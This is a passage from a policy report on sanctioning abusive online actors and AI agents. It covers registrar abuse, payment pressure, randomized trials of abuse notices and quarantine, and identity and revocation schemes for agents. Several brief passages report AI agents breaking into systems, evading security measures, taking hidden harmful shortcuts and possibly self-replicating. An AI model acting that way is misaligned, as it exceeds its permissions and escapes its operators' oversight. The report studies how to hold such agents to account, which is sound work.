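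INFERMAL (2024), a more recent study funded by ICANN, examined what attracts abusers by comparing malicious registrations with the prices, services and checks that registrars offered. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious names, free extras such as web hosting with 88% more, and strict registration requirements with 63% fewer. Registrars that let customers open accounts or register names automatically through a software interface had 401% more, the largest difference. The GNSO plans a separate set of rules for such interfaces.

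These are correlations, and a cheap registrar may be lax in ways the study couldn't measure. But they make sense, because a phisher who expects to lose every name within days cares a lot about price and speed. They also suggest that checks at registration may achieve more than quicker suspensions. Alder could apply this by limiting how many agent accounts a new operator can open automatically.

### Pressure on the merchants' banks

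An online shop that advertises through spam can replace its domain name in minutes, but it still needs a way to take card payments. These go through an acquiring bank, which holds the shop's merchant account and answers to Visa or Mastercard for what the shop sells. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods from such shops, traced the payments, and found that a handful of banks handled them for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software advertised in the spam they studied.

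McCoy and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, examined what happened when brand owners used this weakness. A brand owner or its investigator would buy something from a shop to find out which bank took the payment, then complain to the card network. The network could fine the bank for keeping a merchant who broke the rules, so the bank had a strong reason to close the account. Persistent complaints hit sellers of pirated software especially hard, and some lost the ability to take cards at all. Other sellers began screening out customers who looked like investigators, which must have cost them some real sales.

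A rough example shows why losing a bank account hurt more than losing domain names. Suppose a shop makes $2,000 a day and pays $10 for a domain name. If registrars suspend 20 of its names, it spends $200 on new ones. If its bank closes its account and finding a new bank takes three weeks, it loses $42,000 in sales, enough to replace 4,200 names.

Pressure on an intermediary therefore works best when its customers can't easily replace it and when it can tell which of them are misbehaving. Registrars are mostly easy to replace, because there are thousands of them and some compete by asking few questions. An agent's name is as easy to replace as a domain name, but its payment account or its access to one of the few leading AI models is harder to replace.

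An intermediary's mistakes also do more harm when there are few alternatives to it. A lawful pharmacy that one registrar drops can go to another, but a pharmacy that loses its merchant account because a bank fears fines may have nowhere else to go. Correspondent banks did the same kind of damage when they closed respondents' accounts.

### Takedowns that hit the wrong people

In February 2011, American authorities pursuing child abuse images seized the domain name mooo.com, under which a free service let anyone create a site. About 84,000 sites went down, and for a few days their visitors saw a government banner about child pornography. The authorities had acted on a whole domain when the abuse was on one part of it, a mistake that ICANN's advisory warns against.

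Microsoft repeated it on a larger scale in June 2014. No-IP ran a service that lets people reach a home computer or security camera whose internet address keeps changing. Microsoft had found about 18,000 No-IP addresses that spread or controlled malware, and persuaded a court to hand over more than 20 of No-IP's domain names without first hearing from the company. Microsoft meant to block the harmful addresses and let the rest through, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic. By No-IP's count, about 4 million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working, or more than 200 for each one Microsoft meant to block.

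No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it about the malware. It got its domain names back within days, and Microsoft later accepted that No-IP hadn't knowingly been involved. Microsoft could sensibly have started by sending No-IP a list of the 18,000 addresses with a deadline. A warning might also have reached the attackers, but that is a much stronger reason for secrecy with a company like Trustname than with one that has 1.8 million mostly ordinary customers.

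Blocklists do similar damage, but less visibly. Many websites refuse traffic from IP addresses that appear on public lists of attackers. But several households may share one address, and an internet provider may give an address to a new customer the next day. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan et al., 2020) examined 151 public blocklists. Between 53% and 60% of them included shared or reassigned addresses, with 30,600 to 45,100 such entries in total. A single entry could affect up to 78 legitimate users, for up to 44 days.

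Those are the extremes. The study measured who could lose access but did not check whether any website had turned them away. It also probably missed many shared addresses, because it looked for them through users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Such lists are likely to harm agents more than people, because many operators rent computers from the same few cloud companies. If Alder blocks an address because of one agent, it may also block agents run by companies it has never heard of.

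### What a fall in abuse can't prove

Suppose a registrar cracks down and its phishing names fall from 1,000 a month to 200, while phishing names at all other registrars rise from 9,000 to 9,700. The registrar can truthfully report an 80% fall, but the total has fallen by only 1%. Comparing the registrar with the others would exaggerate the crackdown's effect even more, because some of their increase is phishing that it drove away. To measure that shift, a researcher would have to follow the same phishers from one registrar to the next, which phishers try hard to prevent.

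Timing also makes it hard to tell what an intervention achieved. Registrars tend to crack down when abuse is unusually high, so some of the decline afterward would have happened anyway. Other events can also reduce abuse during the same period. SpamIt, one of the largest programs that paid spammers to advertise pharmacies, shut down in the fall of 2010, around the time of eNom's agreement, so a drop in pharmacy spam that winter could have come from either.

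Even Trustname's figures can be interpreted in more than one way. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that the share of Trustname's domain names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January 2026 to about 10% in August, while the registrar was introducing a series of improvements. ICANN concluded that the improvements hadn't worked. But the public breach notices may have prompted more people to report Trustname's names, or attracted phishers looking for a tolerant registrar.

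Honest customers leaving may also have raised the share without any new phishing, but this can't be the main explanation. If Trustname had 1,500 names, 0.7% would be about ten, and its total would have had to fall to about 100 for those ten to make up 10%. Randomized trials, which assign abuse notices by chance, avoid many of these problems, but they can also miss abuse that moves somewhere the researchers aren't looking.

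## Experiments with notices, public rankings and quarantine

Suppose 200 operators have agents that hoard hotel rooms, and Alder writes to the 100 operators it knows best. A month later, 70 of them have fixed their agents, compared with 40 of the other 100. The letters may have caused the difference, but the operators Alder knows best may simply be more careful. If Alder had instead tossed a coin to decide whether to write to each operator, only chance and the letters would have separated the two groups, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The operators who got no letter would also show how many faults disappear without one.

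Researchers have run trials like this on hacked websites, companies that send spam and households with infected cameras. Like the operator of an AI agent, the people responsible for these machines answer for software they may not have written and don't watch closely.

### Notices to website owners and hosts

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, studied websites that people had reported for spreading malware. After 16 days, 62% of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45% of those that received none. A minimal notice worked no better than no notice, and a second notice from another source made no difference. If the same holds for agents, Alder's complaint would be more effective with its booking records enclosed, and Birch would achieve little by repeating it.

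A complaint might also carry more weight from a respected sender. Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested this on 486 websites hacked by the criminals behind a botnet called Asprox. They sent no notices about roughly half of the sites, which served as a control group. For each of the rest, they sent the same detailed notice to the site's owner and its hosting company from one of three senders: an unknown person with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware, a nonprofit that fights malware. The attackers changed their methods partway through, so the researchers analyzed two campaigns separately.

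| Sender of the notice | Clean after 16 days, first campaign (77 sites) | Clean after 16 days, second campaign (409 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | 26% |
| Unknown individual | 70% | 49% |
| University | 65% | 44% |
| StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

StopBadware's lead in the first campaign rests on about 20 sites per group and could easily be luck, and it had disappeared by the second. The notices themselves clearly helped, raising the share of clean sites in the second campaign from 26% to about 47%, though none of them threatened a penalty. But more than half of the notified sites were still infected, partly because the attackers had become better at hiding their code. The trial also didn't test the reputation a sender earns by being right many times, which a hotel group could build with the operators it deals with.

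Hosting companies probably did much of the cleaning. Of the 240 notices to site owners, 173 bounced, but only one notice to a host did. A small operator may also have nobody reading the complaints it receives, so it makes sense for Alder to write to the software supplier as well.

The notices linked to a page of cleanup advice. Hosts that opened it cleaned 54% of their sites within three days, compared with 29% for the other hosts. This is much weaker evidence, because hosts chose whether to open the page, and those that did may have been more diligent anyway. Over the full 16 days, the difference was also small enough to be due to chance.

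False complaints can also do harm. Çetin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers sent false abuse reports to 22 hosting companies, and 3 of them suspended an account without real evidence. If a hotel acted on complaints this readily, a competitor of the travel company could exploit it by sending false ones.

### Ranking companies by the spam they send

Brooks writes in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* that about 90% of spam comes from infected computers. A company that sends a lot of spam has therefore usually neglected its security rather than tried to sell something. The spam mostly bothers other people, so the company has little reason to spend money on stopping it.

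*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) tested whether publicity would lead companies to reduce the spam sent from their networks. The researchers sorted 7,919 American organizations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One organization in each group received no report. Another received a private report with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses responsible and its rank among its peers. The third received a similar report and was told that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

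Over the next six months, the private reports had no effect. The public ones had no clear effect on organizations that sent little spam, but the quarter of organizations that sent the most cut their spam by about a third. That drop could be luck, since comparing enough subgroups will eventually turn up an effect. But it makes sense that a public ranking would matter most to the companies with the worst figures.

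The private reports failed, which seems to conflict with the website trials, where private notices worked. Perhaps this is because a website notice gave the exact address of a malicious page, and the host could delete that page in minutes. A spam report described a problem spread over a company's network, and the company might have needed to find and clean many machines. Information may be enough when the repair is easy, while publicity may give companies a motive to make harder repairs. No trial has compared the two situations directly, so this remains a guess.

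*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, reports a similar trial on 1,262 companies in six Asian countries and regions. Half were to receive three emails, in July, September and November 2017, with their figures, their rank and a link to a public website. The trial can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information, because the same companies got both.

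Spam fell by roughly 13% relative to the control group on one of the two measures, with no clear change on the other. Among pairs in which the emailed company had already been sending spam, it fell by about 35%. The 35% figure may be too high, because the researchers picked these pairs by the emailed company's past spam, and companies picked when their spam is unusually high tend to send less later anyway. The first two emails reduced spam, but the third made little difference.

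The same emails reported how many phishing sites each company hosted, but the researchers found no overall effect on phishing. They found weak evidence that it fell among ordinary companies and none that it fell among internet providers and web hosts. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a host regards the phisher as a paying customer. Removing a phishing site can lose the host a sale, whereas cleaning an infected office computer loses its owner no income.

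### Quarantine

For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that cut off customers with infected devices. The malware, Mirai, mostly infects cameras, video recorders and storage drives, and uses them to attack other computers, often without the owner noticing.

When the provider learned of an infection, it moved the customer's whole connection into a "walled garden", where the customer could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking, cleanup tools and a forum for elderly people. Any attempt to visit another site led to a page that explained the infection and listed steps for removing it. The provider also emailed this information to the customer.

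Customers could get out of quarantine in three ways. They could fill in a form saying what they had done, which restored the connection at once, but the provider withdrew this option from anyone it had quarantined twice within 30 days. They could also ask the provider's staff to release them, or wait 30 days for automatic release.

For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 40 customers to quarantine, 40 to an email alone and 43 to a control group that heard nothing for two weeks. They counted a device as clean only if it also stayed out of the infection data for another 21 days. After two weeks, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77% of those who got an email and 74% of the control group. Quarantine also cut the median length of an infection from 66 hours to 26.

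The 92% figure overstates the effect of quarantine, because about three quarters of customers in the control group got rid of Mirai without any help. Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, and people often switch cameras and recorders off. But restarts don't fully explain the control group's result, because most of the vulnerable devices the researchers tested in a laboratory caught Mirai again within an hour of restarting. The researchers found no good explanation for why so few customers' devices were reinfected.

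Three of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected after two weeks. At the control group's rate, about ten would have been, so quarantine cleaned up roughly seven extra households. With groups this small, the true benefit of quarantine could plausibly be from about 3 to 33 percentage points. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit from email.

Quarantine caused problems for some customers. Four of the 40 told the provider they couldn't work because of it. Among 97 customers quarantined before the trial, 18 said the same and five threatened to leave. Some ran small businesses on a home connection and lost money. Everyone in a household lost normal access because of one camera, much as Birch's ban affected the travel company's phone desk because of one agent.

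### Which part of the quarantine worked

The quarantined customers lost their connection, but they also got a reason, instructions, access to help and a quick way to get back online. The trial tested all of these together, so it can't show how well disconnection alone would have worked.

The email group also received a reason and instructions, but did hardly better than the control group. Quarantine may have worked because customers couldn't overlook it, rather than because it excluded them. All 18 customers interviewed from the quarantine group remembered their message, compared with only 8 of the 16 from the email group. A full-screen warning that customers could click away might have done as well, with much less disruption.

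The wording of the instructions seems to have mattered less. Before the trial, the provider used a more technical text, and 88% of quarantined customers were clean after two weeks. With the new text, 92% were, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and the two groups came from different months. Many customers also misunderstood the advice. Almost a third of the quarantined customers in the trial said they had run a virus scanner, which does nothing for an infected camera. More than a third disconnected a device, which works even if the customer doesn't know what Mirai is.

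The form that let customers leave quarantine may have helped by giving them a reason to act immediately. It was also easy to abuse, since the provider didn't check what they wrote. To find out what each part of the quarantine contributed, researchers would need more groups, such as one that got an unavoidable warning without losing access and another that lost access without being told why.

eBay's silent block on Muse resembled that last group, so the quarantine result doesn't support it. Alder could copy the provider much more closely by refusing new bookings from the travel company's agent, honoring those already made, sending the cancellation records and restoring access once the company reports that it has capped the number of rooms. Rules for appeals and reinstatement would have to settle how much proof Alder could ask for.

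### Experiments on sanctions among AI agents

AI agents have also sanctioned one another in laboratory games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents built on various language models decide repeatedly how much to contribute to a common pot. Everyone shared the proceeds, so each agent had an incentive to contribute nothing. The agents could choose between a group without sanctions and one in which members could spend their own points to reward or penalize each other.

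The results depended heavily on the model. Cooperation stayed high with some models and declined over time with others. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated surprisingly badly. Results also differed widely by model in an experiment that Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes published in December 2024. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more when they could pay to punish others, but agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

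The penalty in both games was a loss of points, which is more like a fine than Alder closing an account. Neither experiment measured how a human operator responds, so the results can't show whether the travel company would change its agent's instructions, ignore the penalty or open a new account.

### Careless operators and deliberate ones

Most people in the field trials were careless or unaware. They gained nothing from an infected camera or a hacked website, so once they noticed the problem, the only obstacle was the effort of fixing it. The travel company's original oversight is similar, and a cap would be easy to add. The trials suggest that a detailed letter might well be enough for an operator like that, and that a short suspension with a clear way to get it lifted might reach a company that doesn't read its mail.

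These experiments give much less reason for optimism about an operator that expects to gain $60,000 by hoarding. A notice about the hoarding would give it no new information, and if it can restore its access by filling in a form, it will do so and carry on. It will probably behave more like the web hosts that ignored their phishing figures than the households with infected cameras. Publicity might still work if the operator's customers cared, but travelers who get a cheaper room may not mind that a hotel lost money on five others.

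The quarantined households also had little chance to evade the provider, which knew the customer behind each connection even when the internet address changed. A household can't easily switch providers quickly, either. Alder sees only accounts, so when one becomes inactive after a block, it can't tell whether the operator fixed its agent, moved to Birch or came back under another name.

A large booking platform could test this on operators whose agents drop too many rooms. It could randomly leave some alone for two weeks, send others the evidence, suspend others with a reason and a way to be reinstated, and block the rest without explanation. It should put all the clients of one software supplier in the same group, because a supplier that hears from one client may fix the fault for everyone. It would also have to count dropped rooms at every hotel it serves and look for new accounts with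 the same owners or payment details.

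## Proposed systems for tracing, revoking and reinstating agents

If Alder blocks the travel company's agent, the agent can still book a room under a new account name, because an ordinary booking request doesn't show who operates the agent. Several proposals would attach that information to an agent, and a few existing systems already do so in part. They differ mainly in who may see the operator's name and who may cut the agent off.

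### From an action to an operator

A hotel can trace an agent's booking to its operator only if the agent has a credential, a digital document in which a trusted body confirms something about the agent, such as that a verified company runs it. The agent must also sign each request with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the request. Somebody must also keep a record of which person or company operates the agent that holds the key.

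Without the signature, the travel company could deny that its agent made a booking, or a rival could make bookings in its name. Alder also needs the record, because otherwise it would know that one agent had made hundreds of reservations but not whom to bill.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. When the operator is known, a legal case can at least start there. OpenAI was known to be running the model that broke into Hugging Face, and Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over that and other alleged attacks.

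Tracing an action gets harder when many agents take part. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new connection runs through a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. A signature would show whose key was used to approve it, but not necessarily which copy used the key, since copies can share one.

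### China's divided record

The simplest arrangement is to show the operator's name to everyone the agent deals with. A travel company gives up little privacy this way, because its name is already on its website. But somebody who uses an agent to compare clinics may not want every clinic to know who is asking.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system meant to protect such a person. The person first proves their identity, including through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number for that person but no name. The person then registers an agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential showing that the agent is registered to a verified person.

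When the agent visits a shop that requires the credential, it presents a fresh proof based on it, and the shop keeps the proof on record. The ministry can match the reference number to a name but doesn't know about the agent, while the Center can match the number to the agent but doesn't know the name. To identify the person, a legal authority has to order the Center to hand over the number and then order the ministry to match it to a name.

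A thief who breaks into either database gets only half of the link, but a government that can command both bodies gets all of it, and no technical barrier stops an improper request. The person isn't told about the trace, and neither body's log records all of it. The system's designers acknowledge that a critic could call it "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They also concede that a cryptographic design, in which several parties must cooperate before anyone can identify a person, would resist abuse better. These admissions are useful, but the designers are assessing their own system, and the first author has a commercial interest in it.

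The design is worse for victims than open identification. A shop that loses $300 to an anonymous agent can't find out whom to sue without first persuading an authority to order a trace. A foreign shop would have even more trouble, because countries have no agreement to recognize one another's agent identities. Companies are a simpler case, because the system checks them against China's register of organizations and their identities are mostly public.

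### Why a shop can ban only the agent

Each agent in the Chinese system has a permanent public address, so a shop can refuse that agent for good. But the person who registered it can get around the ban by registering another agent, without repeating the face check, and the shop cannot tell that the two are connected.

The State Information Center knows which agents share a reference number, so it can revoke all their credentials without learning whose agents they are. Because agents prove their status at each visit, the revocation takes effect the next time one of them visits a shop that checks. Shops that don't ask for proof can keep dealing with the agents.

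Only authorized government agencies may request a revocation. The Center could technically act alone, but its procedures forbid it. He and colleagues leave open which agencies qualify, whether a revocation cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, whether the person can appeal, and whether anyone will publish figures. These gaps matter because the penalty is so broad. If a person has two agents, one that hoards concert tickets and one that orders medicine, a revocation could stop both.

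A less drastic remedy is possible in principle, because the ministry's service already gives the same person a different reference number for each organization. If Alder received its own number for each customer, it could ban a person without learning their name, as with the once-per-community certificate that Friedman and Resnick preferred. Birch would see a different number for the same person, so the two hotels couldn't combine their records on that customer or warn each other about a cheat.

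The system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, but there seems to have been no announcement that it did. Registration is voluntary under current law, so the system's reach will depend on how many shops demand the credential. He and his colleagues have committed to publishing whatever figures they can clear for release, including how often authorities trace someone. They have also committed not to treat a low number of traces as proof of deterrence, since it could equally mean that few people had registered.

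### Systems already running

Other Chinese systems did start in 2026. In October, China's domain name registry, which would issue agents' addresses in the two-agency project, launched a separate platform with Alibaba Cloud. According to IT168, the platform builds on the domain name system, issues certificates and keeps a tamper-proof log of registrations.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, is testing another network in Beijing and Xiamen. An official there explained it to Xinhuanet by asking what an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Securities Times reported that the network opened to applicants in October. National standards for connecting agents appeared over the summer, and 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents received identity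 codes at the launch. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standards are also meant to cut costs and persuade more businesses to use agents. The number of codes issued is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become easier to hold responsible.

Outside China, the most direct tool is the signed web request. Under Web Bot Auth, a developer publishes its public key at a standard web address, and its agent signs each request to a site. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. The signature proves that a request came from OpenAI's agent but doesn't identify the user who sent it, so such a signature wouldn't have helped The RealReal single out a shopper who was holding listings.

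Card networks can come closer to identifying an agent's user, because a bank has already checked who holds the card. Visa and Mastercard both announced programs for AI agents in 2025. Visa's lets approved agents identify themselves to merchants with signed messages. Mastercard's gives each agent its own substitute card number, which the network can cancel without canceling the card. But neither program can do much about an agent that reserves rooms without paying.

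Registries on public blockchains are the easiest to join. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent an entry where others can leave reviews. Anyone can create a new entry for a transaction fee, so a banned agent can return cheaply. The owner can also sell an entry, and a buyer might pay well for one with a good record.

A gateway for travel merchants in Asia comes closest to what Alder needs. *Affinidi与讯联数据(CardInfoLink) 上线AI智能体可信治理系统, 填补信任层空白* (中华网, 2026), a company announcement, describes a system from the payments company CardInfoLink and its partner Affinidi that admits only authorized agents and keeps a verifiable record of each interaction. Customers confirm each purchase themselves. A similar rule for reservations would probably have caught the travel company's fault, since most travelers would wonder why they had to approve six rooms. The announcement shows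 that such a gateway can operate commercially, but not that it makes agents behave better.

### Making the agent pay as well

All of these systems trace an agent to a person or company. Arbel and colleagues also want the agent to have something to lose, so they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and the law would require it to have identifiable human owners.

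Every act of an A-corp would have to carry its digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass on narrower permissions, such as one to book rooms for up to $300 but not to borrow money. An act without the certificate would not legally be the A-corp's. Alder would have a strong reason to check the certificate, because otherwise it might have nobody to charge for the room. Arbel and colleagues would also set up a registry, and they turn to legal mandates because they expect too few operators to join voluntarily.

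Proponents want to penalize the agent because its owner can't review every decision it makes. An agent may take a harmful shortcut to finish its task and tell no one. If the likely penalty would take away money or computing power that the agent needs for the task, a capable agent should avoid the shortcut. The agent doesn't have to be conscious for this argument to hold, but the penalty has to reach the right agent, which is difficult when eighteen copies are working together.

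Arbel and colleagues expect competition among A-corps to solve that problem. If a managing AI shares the certificate with an AI pursuing other goals, the second AI could take the A-corp's money. Badly run A-corps would go broke, and the survivors would be groups of AIs that act together consistently enough for a penalty to influence them.

This is the most speculative part of the proposal. In the laboratory games, language models varied widely in how they responded to penalties, and some hardly improved. Shavell's problem also applies, since an A-corp with $5,000 in assets would have little reason to prevent a $100,000 loss. The human owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and lawmakers could require A-corps to hold a minimum amount of assets. With both rules, pressure on the owners might provide most of the deterrence, and it would matter less whether the AI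 itself responded to penalties.

Holding the agent to account makes more sense when no owner can be found. For an agent that outlives its owner and pays for its own servers, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a remedy from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is hidden behind foreign companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

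The comparison with ships fits the money better than the software. A ship can be in only one harbor, but a court that seizes one copy of an agent may leave another running elsewhere. Seizing the money that pays for the servers would be more effective, as long as agents need rented servers. But Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data center.

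### When a hotel may refuse

None of this determines when Alder should have to admit an agent it can identify. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies that question with an economic model of a user, an agent's provider and a platform, such as a shop or hotel site where the user has an account. The provider has to spend money adapting its agent to the platform before the three bargain over the gains.

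The model divides those gains by the Shapley method, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Suppose a traveler and a hotel produce $60 of value when the traveler books by hand, and $120 when the provider's agent does the booking. If the hotel can shut the agent out, the provider adds $60 when it joins last and nothing otherwise. It joins last in two of the six possible orders, so its share is $20. If adapting the agent costs $22, the provider won't do it, even though the agent would add $60 of value.

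Now suppose the traveler has a right to use the agent, and the traveler and the agent can produce $60 together even if the hotel won't cooperate. The agent then also adds $60 when it joins second, after the traveler. The provider's share rises to $30, so it earns $8 after its costs and builds the agent. But the provider has no reason to pay for a $6 safeguard that would prevent $10 of harm to hotels and other guests.

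Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. An agent that meets a risk standard gets protected access, which means the hotel can't refuse it merely for being software. The hotel may still refuse an agent that falls below the standard. In the example, the provider now installs the safeguard, because it earns $2 by doing so and would lose $2 if it built the agent without it.

The standard would cover things like the user's permission, limits on how many requests the agent sends, and records that others can check. The user must be able to withdraw permission at any time. An agent that gets around security measures would lose its protection. If Amazon's account is right, Comet would have lost that protection in August 2025.

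Zhang and Xu don't think the same answer suits every platform. It might be reasonable to require a hotel site to admit certified agents, while a social network could need more control because an agent that reads one user's messages also reads what that user's friends wrote. They also propose "evidence-based refusal". For that to help an operator, a hotel would have to record why it refused the agent, tell the operator, and allow time for a repair and an appeal. Nobody has tried certified delegation in practice, and the paper's simulations use chosen values to illustrate the mechanism.

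### One withdrawal for every hotel

Sometimes the travel company will want to stop its own agent quickly. When it withdrew the agent's permission to reserve 50 rooms but didn't tell Birch, it probably still had to pay because of apparent authority. It could write to every hotel, but letters take time, and the agent might contact a hotel the company has never dealt with.

Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Terms that software can read would state what the agent may do, and each act would be checked against them as it happens. The design includes a "legal kill switch" for ending an agent's authority. If every hotel made this check before accepting a booking, the company could withdraw the agent's authority once and the agent would then fail the check at every hotel.

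Small delays would still matter. If hotels stored the answer for an hour to save time, an agent that makes 60,000 reservations a month, or about 83 an hour, could get dozens of bookings through after the withdrawal. Hotels outside the scheme would keep accepting the agent until somebody told them.

A mistaken withdrawal would spread just as fast, so a complaint from Alder or Cedar shouldn't be enough to end the agent's authority everywhere, especially since Cedar is about to launch a rival agent. Reid and colleagues describe agent identity standards as missing infrastructure, and note that once agents work across organizations, some controls can't be applied by any one operator alone. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

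### Alder's dispute from block to reinstatement

Suppose the travel company's agent signs its requests, and a public register lists the company's name and an address for complaints. On Monday morning, Alder's software finds that the agent has reserved six rooms for each of 40 trips. Alder refuses new reservations from the agent but keeps taking bookings by phone. It also asks the company to choose one room for each trip, so that no traveler arrives to find their booking canceled. The refusal includes a short reason that the agent's software can pass on.

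By noon Alder has sent the signed booking records to the company, with a copy to the software supplier, and explained which rule the agent broke and what would lift the block. The company checks the signatures first. If an impostor had been using the company's name, the signatures wouldn't match its key, and Alder should restore access at once. They match, so the company stops every running copy of the agent. It finds that nobody limited the number of rooms the agent could book, adds a cap and reports the repair on Wednesday.

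Alder then lets the agent book 20 trips. The old version would have made 120 reservations and the repaired one makes 20, so one day is enough to show that the cap works. Alder restores full access on Friday but keeps counting reservations, because the company could still remove the cap later. Alder can be fairly trusting the first time, as the internet provider was in the quarantine trial, but if the agent hoards again within a month, Alder should ask to see the setting itself. Restoring access doesn't settle Alder's claim for the rooms that stood empty.

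If Alder ignores the repair, the company needs someone else to decide whether the block should be lifted. Hotels and booking companies could jointly pay for an independent reviewer, who would have to decide within a few days because the agent loses business every day it is blocked. The company should see all the evidence Alder relies on, whereas people seeking removal from a sanctions list often don't see all the evidence against them.

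The company might instead come back through a second company with the same owner. Alder would then have good reason to exclude the operator, including its phone desk, for a fixed period and to send other hotels the evidence so they can judge for themselves. If the supplier's default is at fault and the supplier won't change it, Alder could ask each client to prove that it has set a limit. The dozen careful companies that Cedar refused could have proved this in minutes.

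### Costs, gatekeepers and straw owners

Like hotels' own checks, certification would burden small operators most. At $20,000 a year, it would cost about 17 cents a trip for an operator arranging 10,000 trips a month and about $167 a trip for one arranging ten. Hotels could admit small uncertified agents under a low limit on reservations, since an agent that may hold only three rooms can't do much damage. That would keep small operators in business, though they would have to pay for certification once they grew.

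Large companies could also use credentials to keep rivals out. Amazon would have a conflict of interest if it decided which shopping agents were safe enough to compete with its own. A published standard and an outside certifier would reduce that conflict. But large companies can afford to send people to the meetings where the standard is written, and certifiers that compete for customers may become lenient, as some domain registrars did.

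Hiding names doesn't give users complete privacy either. In the Chinese system, shops can combine their records on an agent because its public address is the same everywhere. He and colleagues observe that the appointments an agent books for one household may reveal whose agent it is. A separate address for each shop would make records harder to combine, but shops would also find it harder to recognize an agent that had cheated elsewhere.

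Straw owners are the most serious problem for any system that relies on verified names. A cheat can use payment, threats or deception to get someone else to register the agents, and the trace then leads to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a black market in such registrations, because every real-name system has produced one. Their design lowers the price per agent because it checks each person only once. If a straw owner charges $500 and registers 100 agents, the cheat pays $5 per agent, far too little to deter hoarding.

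Limiting the number of agents per person, or requiring a deposit for each agent, would make it more expensive to use straw owners, who are paid to register agents for someone else. Revoking all of a straw owner's agents together would at least force the cheat to find another straw owner. Investigators can also ask the straw owner who paid, but someone who answered an anonymous advertisement may not know.
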